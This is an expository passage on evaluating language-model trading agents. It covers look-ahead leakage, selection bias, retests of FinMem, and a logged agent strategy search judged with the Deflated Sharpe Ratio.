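Dated models are the cleanest way to test a language model on old data. Their main weakness is that they are small. Training each DatedGPT model took roughly 2,000 hours on a specialised chip, which a university can afford, but the result is far less capable than the models a firm would use, so a backtest of it is weak evidence of how a firm's model would perform. Some hindsight also remains, because researchers chose the models' design years after the forecast dates. Yan and colleagues also used modern language models to prepare the examples that taught their models to follow instructions. They limited the risk of hindsight by checking that each example contained only words from its source document and a list of connecting words.

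Anonymising the inputs, by replacing each company's name with a label such as "company 1", is much cheaper and works with any model. But the model may still recognise the company from other details, and if it doesn't, it can't use legitimate background knowledge about the company.

The FINCAD study tested this remedy by ranking eleven models on how well they traded an S&P 500 index fund from 2010 to 2020, then comparing that ranking with the one for 2025. A good remedy should bring the two rankings closer together.

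| Correction | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Anonymised inputs | 0.55 |
| Stronger warning not to use later knowledge | 0.48 |
| FINCAD | 0.85 |

Anonymising the inputs and warning the model both made the old backtest a worse predictor of the new one. This evidence is weak because it comes from eleven models and a single later year. The correlations are averages over 330 sets of seven models, but the sets overlap, so they add little information. FINCAD's advantage over no correction also disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

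In a live test, the model makes its forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes can't leak. Paleka and colleagues consider this the ideal test, but it takes months or years, and by the time it ends the model may be out of date. A live test of many models still needs a correction for selection, which makes the wait longer.

### Retests of published trading agents

Many researchers now let language models trade on their own in simulated markets. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 such systems. Only 50 of the studies reported splitting their data chronologically, and only 47 reported trading costs.

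The tests have often been short as well. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists published systems tested over periods of three months to two years, some on as few as three shares. The paper retests two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, starting with the six months from October 2022 to April 2023 in which FinMem had looked good.

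| FinMem's Sharpe ratio | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 2.68 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| Retest with GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 1.70 | 0.30 | −0.55 |
| Retest with GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.97 | 0.79 |

Share prices were the same in all three rows, so the differences must come from details such as the language model, randomness in its answers and the assumed trading costs. Changing the language model was enough to turn a loss on Microsoft into a gain. Simple rules and older forecasting methods often matched or beat FinMem.

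Li and colleagues then extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, using rolling windows and including companies that had since left the stock market. The advantages reported in the original papers mostly shrank or vanished. The language models were too cautious when the market rose and lost heavily when it fell. Their failure is more convincing because their training data covered nearly all of those years, which should have helped them. Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models also failed despite an advantage. Testing on more data makes it harder for a lucky strategy to look good, but it doesn't show how many versions the original researchers tried.

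### An agent that records every trial

An AI agent can try a hundred strategies before its user sees any results. The system that Eray Gençay built for *What survives honest evaluation?* logs every strategy the agent tries and restricts what it can propose. The agent assembles strategies from an approved list of inputs, such as the return over the past year, and can't write its own code. None of the approved inputs uses future data.

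Gençay first asked GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, for 100 strategies for trading shares of large American companies. The model saw results only for 2017 to 2021, and Gençay kept 2022 to 2025 as a holdout. The log recorded 102 trials, including a few reference strategies. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, then did the same task. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which corrects for the number of trials, must reach 0.95.

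| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Holding all the shares equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

(The last figure treats holding the shares as a strategy chosen in advance, with no search to correct for.)

GPT-4.1's best strategy bought shares that had recently done badly, taking trading volume into account. It beat the market by a wide margin in the first period, but over the four years of the second it earned 4.7 percent, while holding the shares earned 40.8 percent. Its probability of backtest overfitting was only 1 percent, because it still ranked well among the agent's other strategies, most of which lost money.

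The strategy correctly failed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test, but only narrowly. GPT-4.1's 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of inputs. If Gençay had counted 22 trials instead of 102, with the same spread of results, the ratio would have been about 0.96 and the strategy would have passed. As with human searches, the result can depend on how the researcher counts near-copies.

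Gençay repeated the GPT-4.1 search five times with 18 trials each. All five winners made money on the holdout, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the correction for the number of trials. In a separate test on 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, gold and other assets, the agent chose strategies using data from 2007 to 2016. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 in those years and −0.23 from 2017 to 2025. This time the probability of backtest overfitting was 80 percent, a clear warning before Gençay looked at the holdout.

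None of the agents' strategies passed, but that doesn't prove they were all worthless. Gençay certified a strategy only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its holdout Sharpe ratio excluded zero. Over four years, passing requires a ratio of about 1, which even the market did not reach. Over the nine-year holdout, holding the 39 funds and holding the S&P 500 both passed, so a strategy can be certified when there is enough data. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would need about eleven years of data to pass.

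### Why leakage and selection need separate corrections

Gençay also planted a strategy that cheated by using the next day's return as an input. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 on the holdout, and its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The correction for selection didn't catch the cheating because it only tests whether luck could explain the result, and a result this good was too unlikely to be luck. The holdout didn't expose the cheating either, because the strategy used the next day's return there too.

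A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but most leaks have much smaller effects. In the DatedGPT study, the leak raised the ratio from 3.20 to 3.65, and a researcher who saw only the 3.65 could not tell that anything was wrong. Researchers have to find leaks by checking where the data and the model came from.

Preventing leaks doesn't correct for selection either. GPT-4.1's best strategy used only approved inputs, yet its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18. A researcher who runs FINCAD on eleven models and picks the one with the best corrected backtest has reduced the leak but hasn't corrected for choosing the best of eleven.

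The two faults can make each other worse. An agent that tries many prompts may settle on the one that best triggers the model's memory. Correcting for the number of prompts would then make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Gençay's list of approved inputs can't keep out all information about the test years, because the agent's weights may already contain some. An agent trained on text about which strategies did well after 2021 could propose them without using any forbidden input. A human designer who remembers a crash poses the same problem. Knowledge of the test years should have helped the agents, so it can't explain why their strategies failed, but it would cast doubt on a success.

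Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, argue that researchers should backtest the agent as well as the strategies it finds. They propose rerunning the whole search at a series of past dates, each time with only the data available by then, and scoring the agent's choices on data from the following years. This extends nested walk-forward testing to the discovery process, which none of the earlier systems they surveyed had done. The test shows whether an agent finds useful strategies repeatedly or got lucky once. But an agent restricted to data available in 2010 still runs on a model trained on text about later years. Pan and colleagues don't require a model whose training data ends by the search date, because they consider the remaining risk modest for their task.
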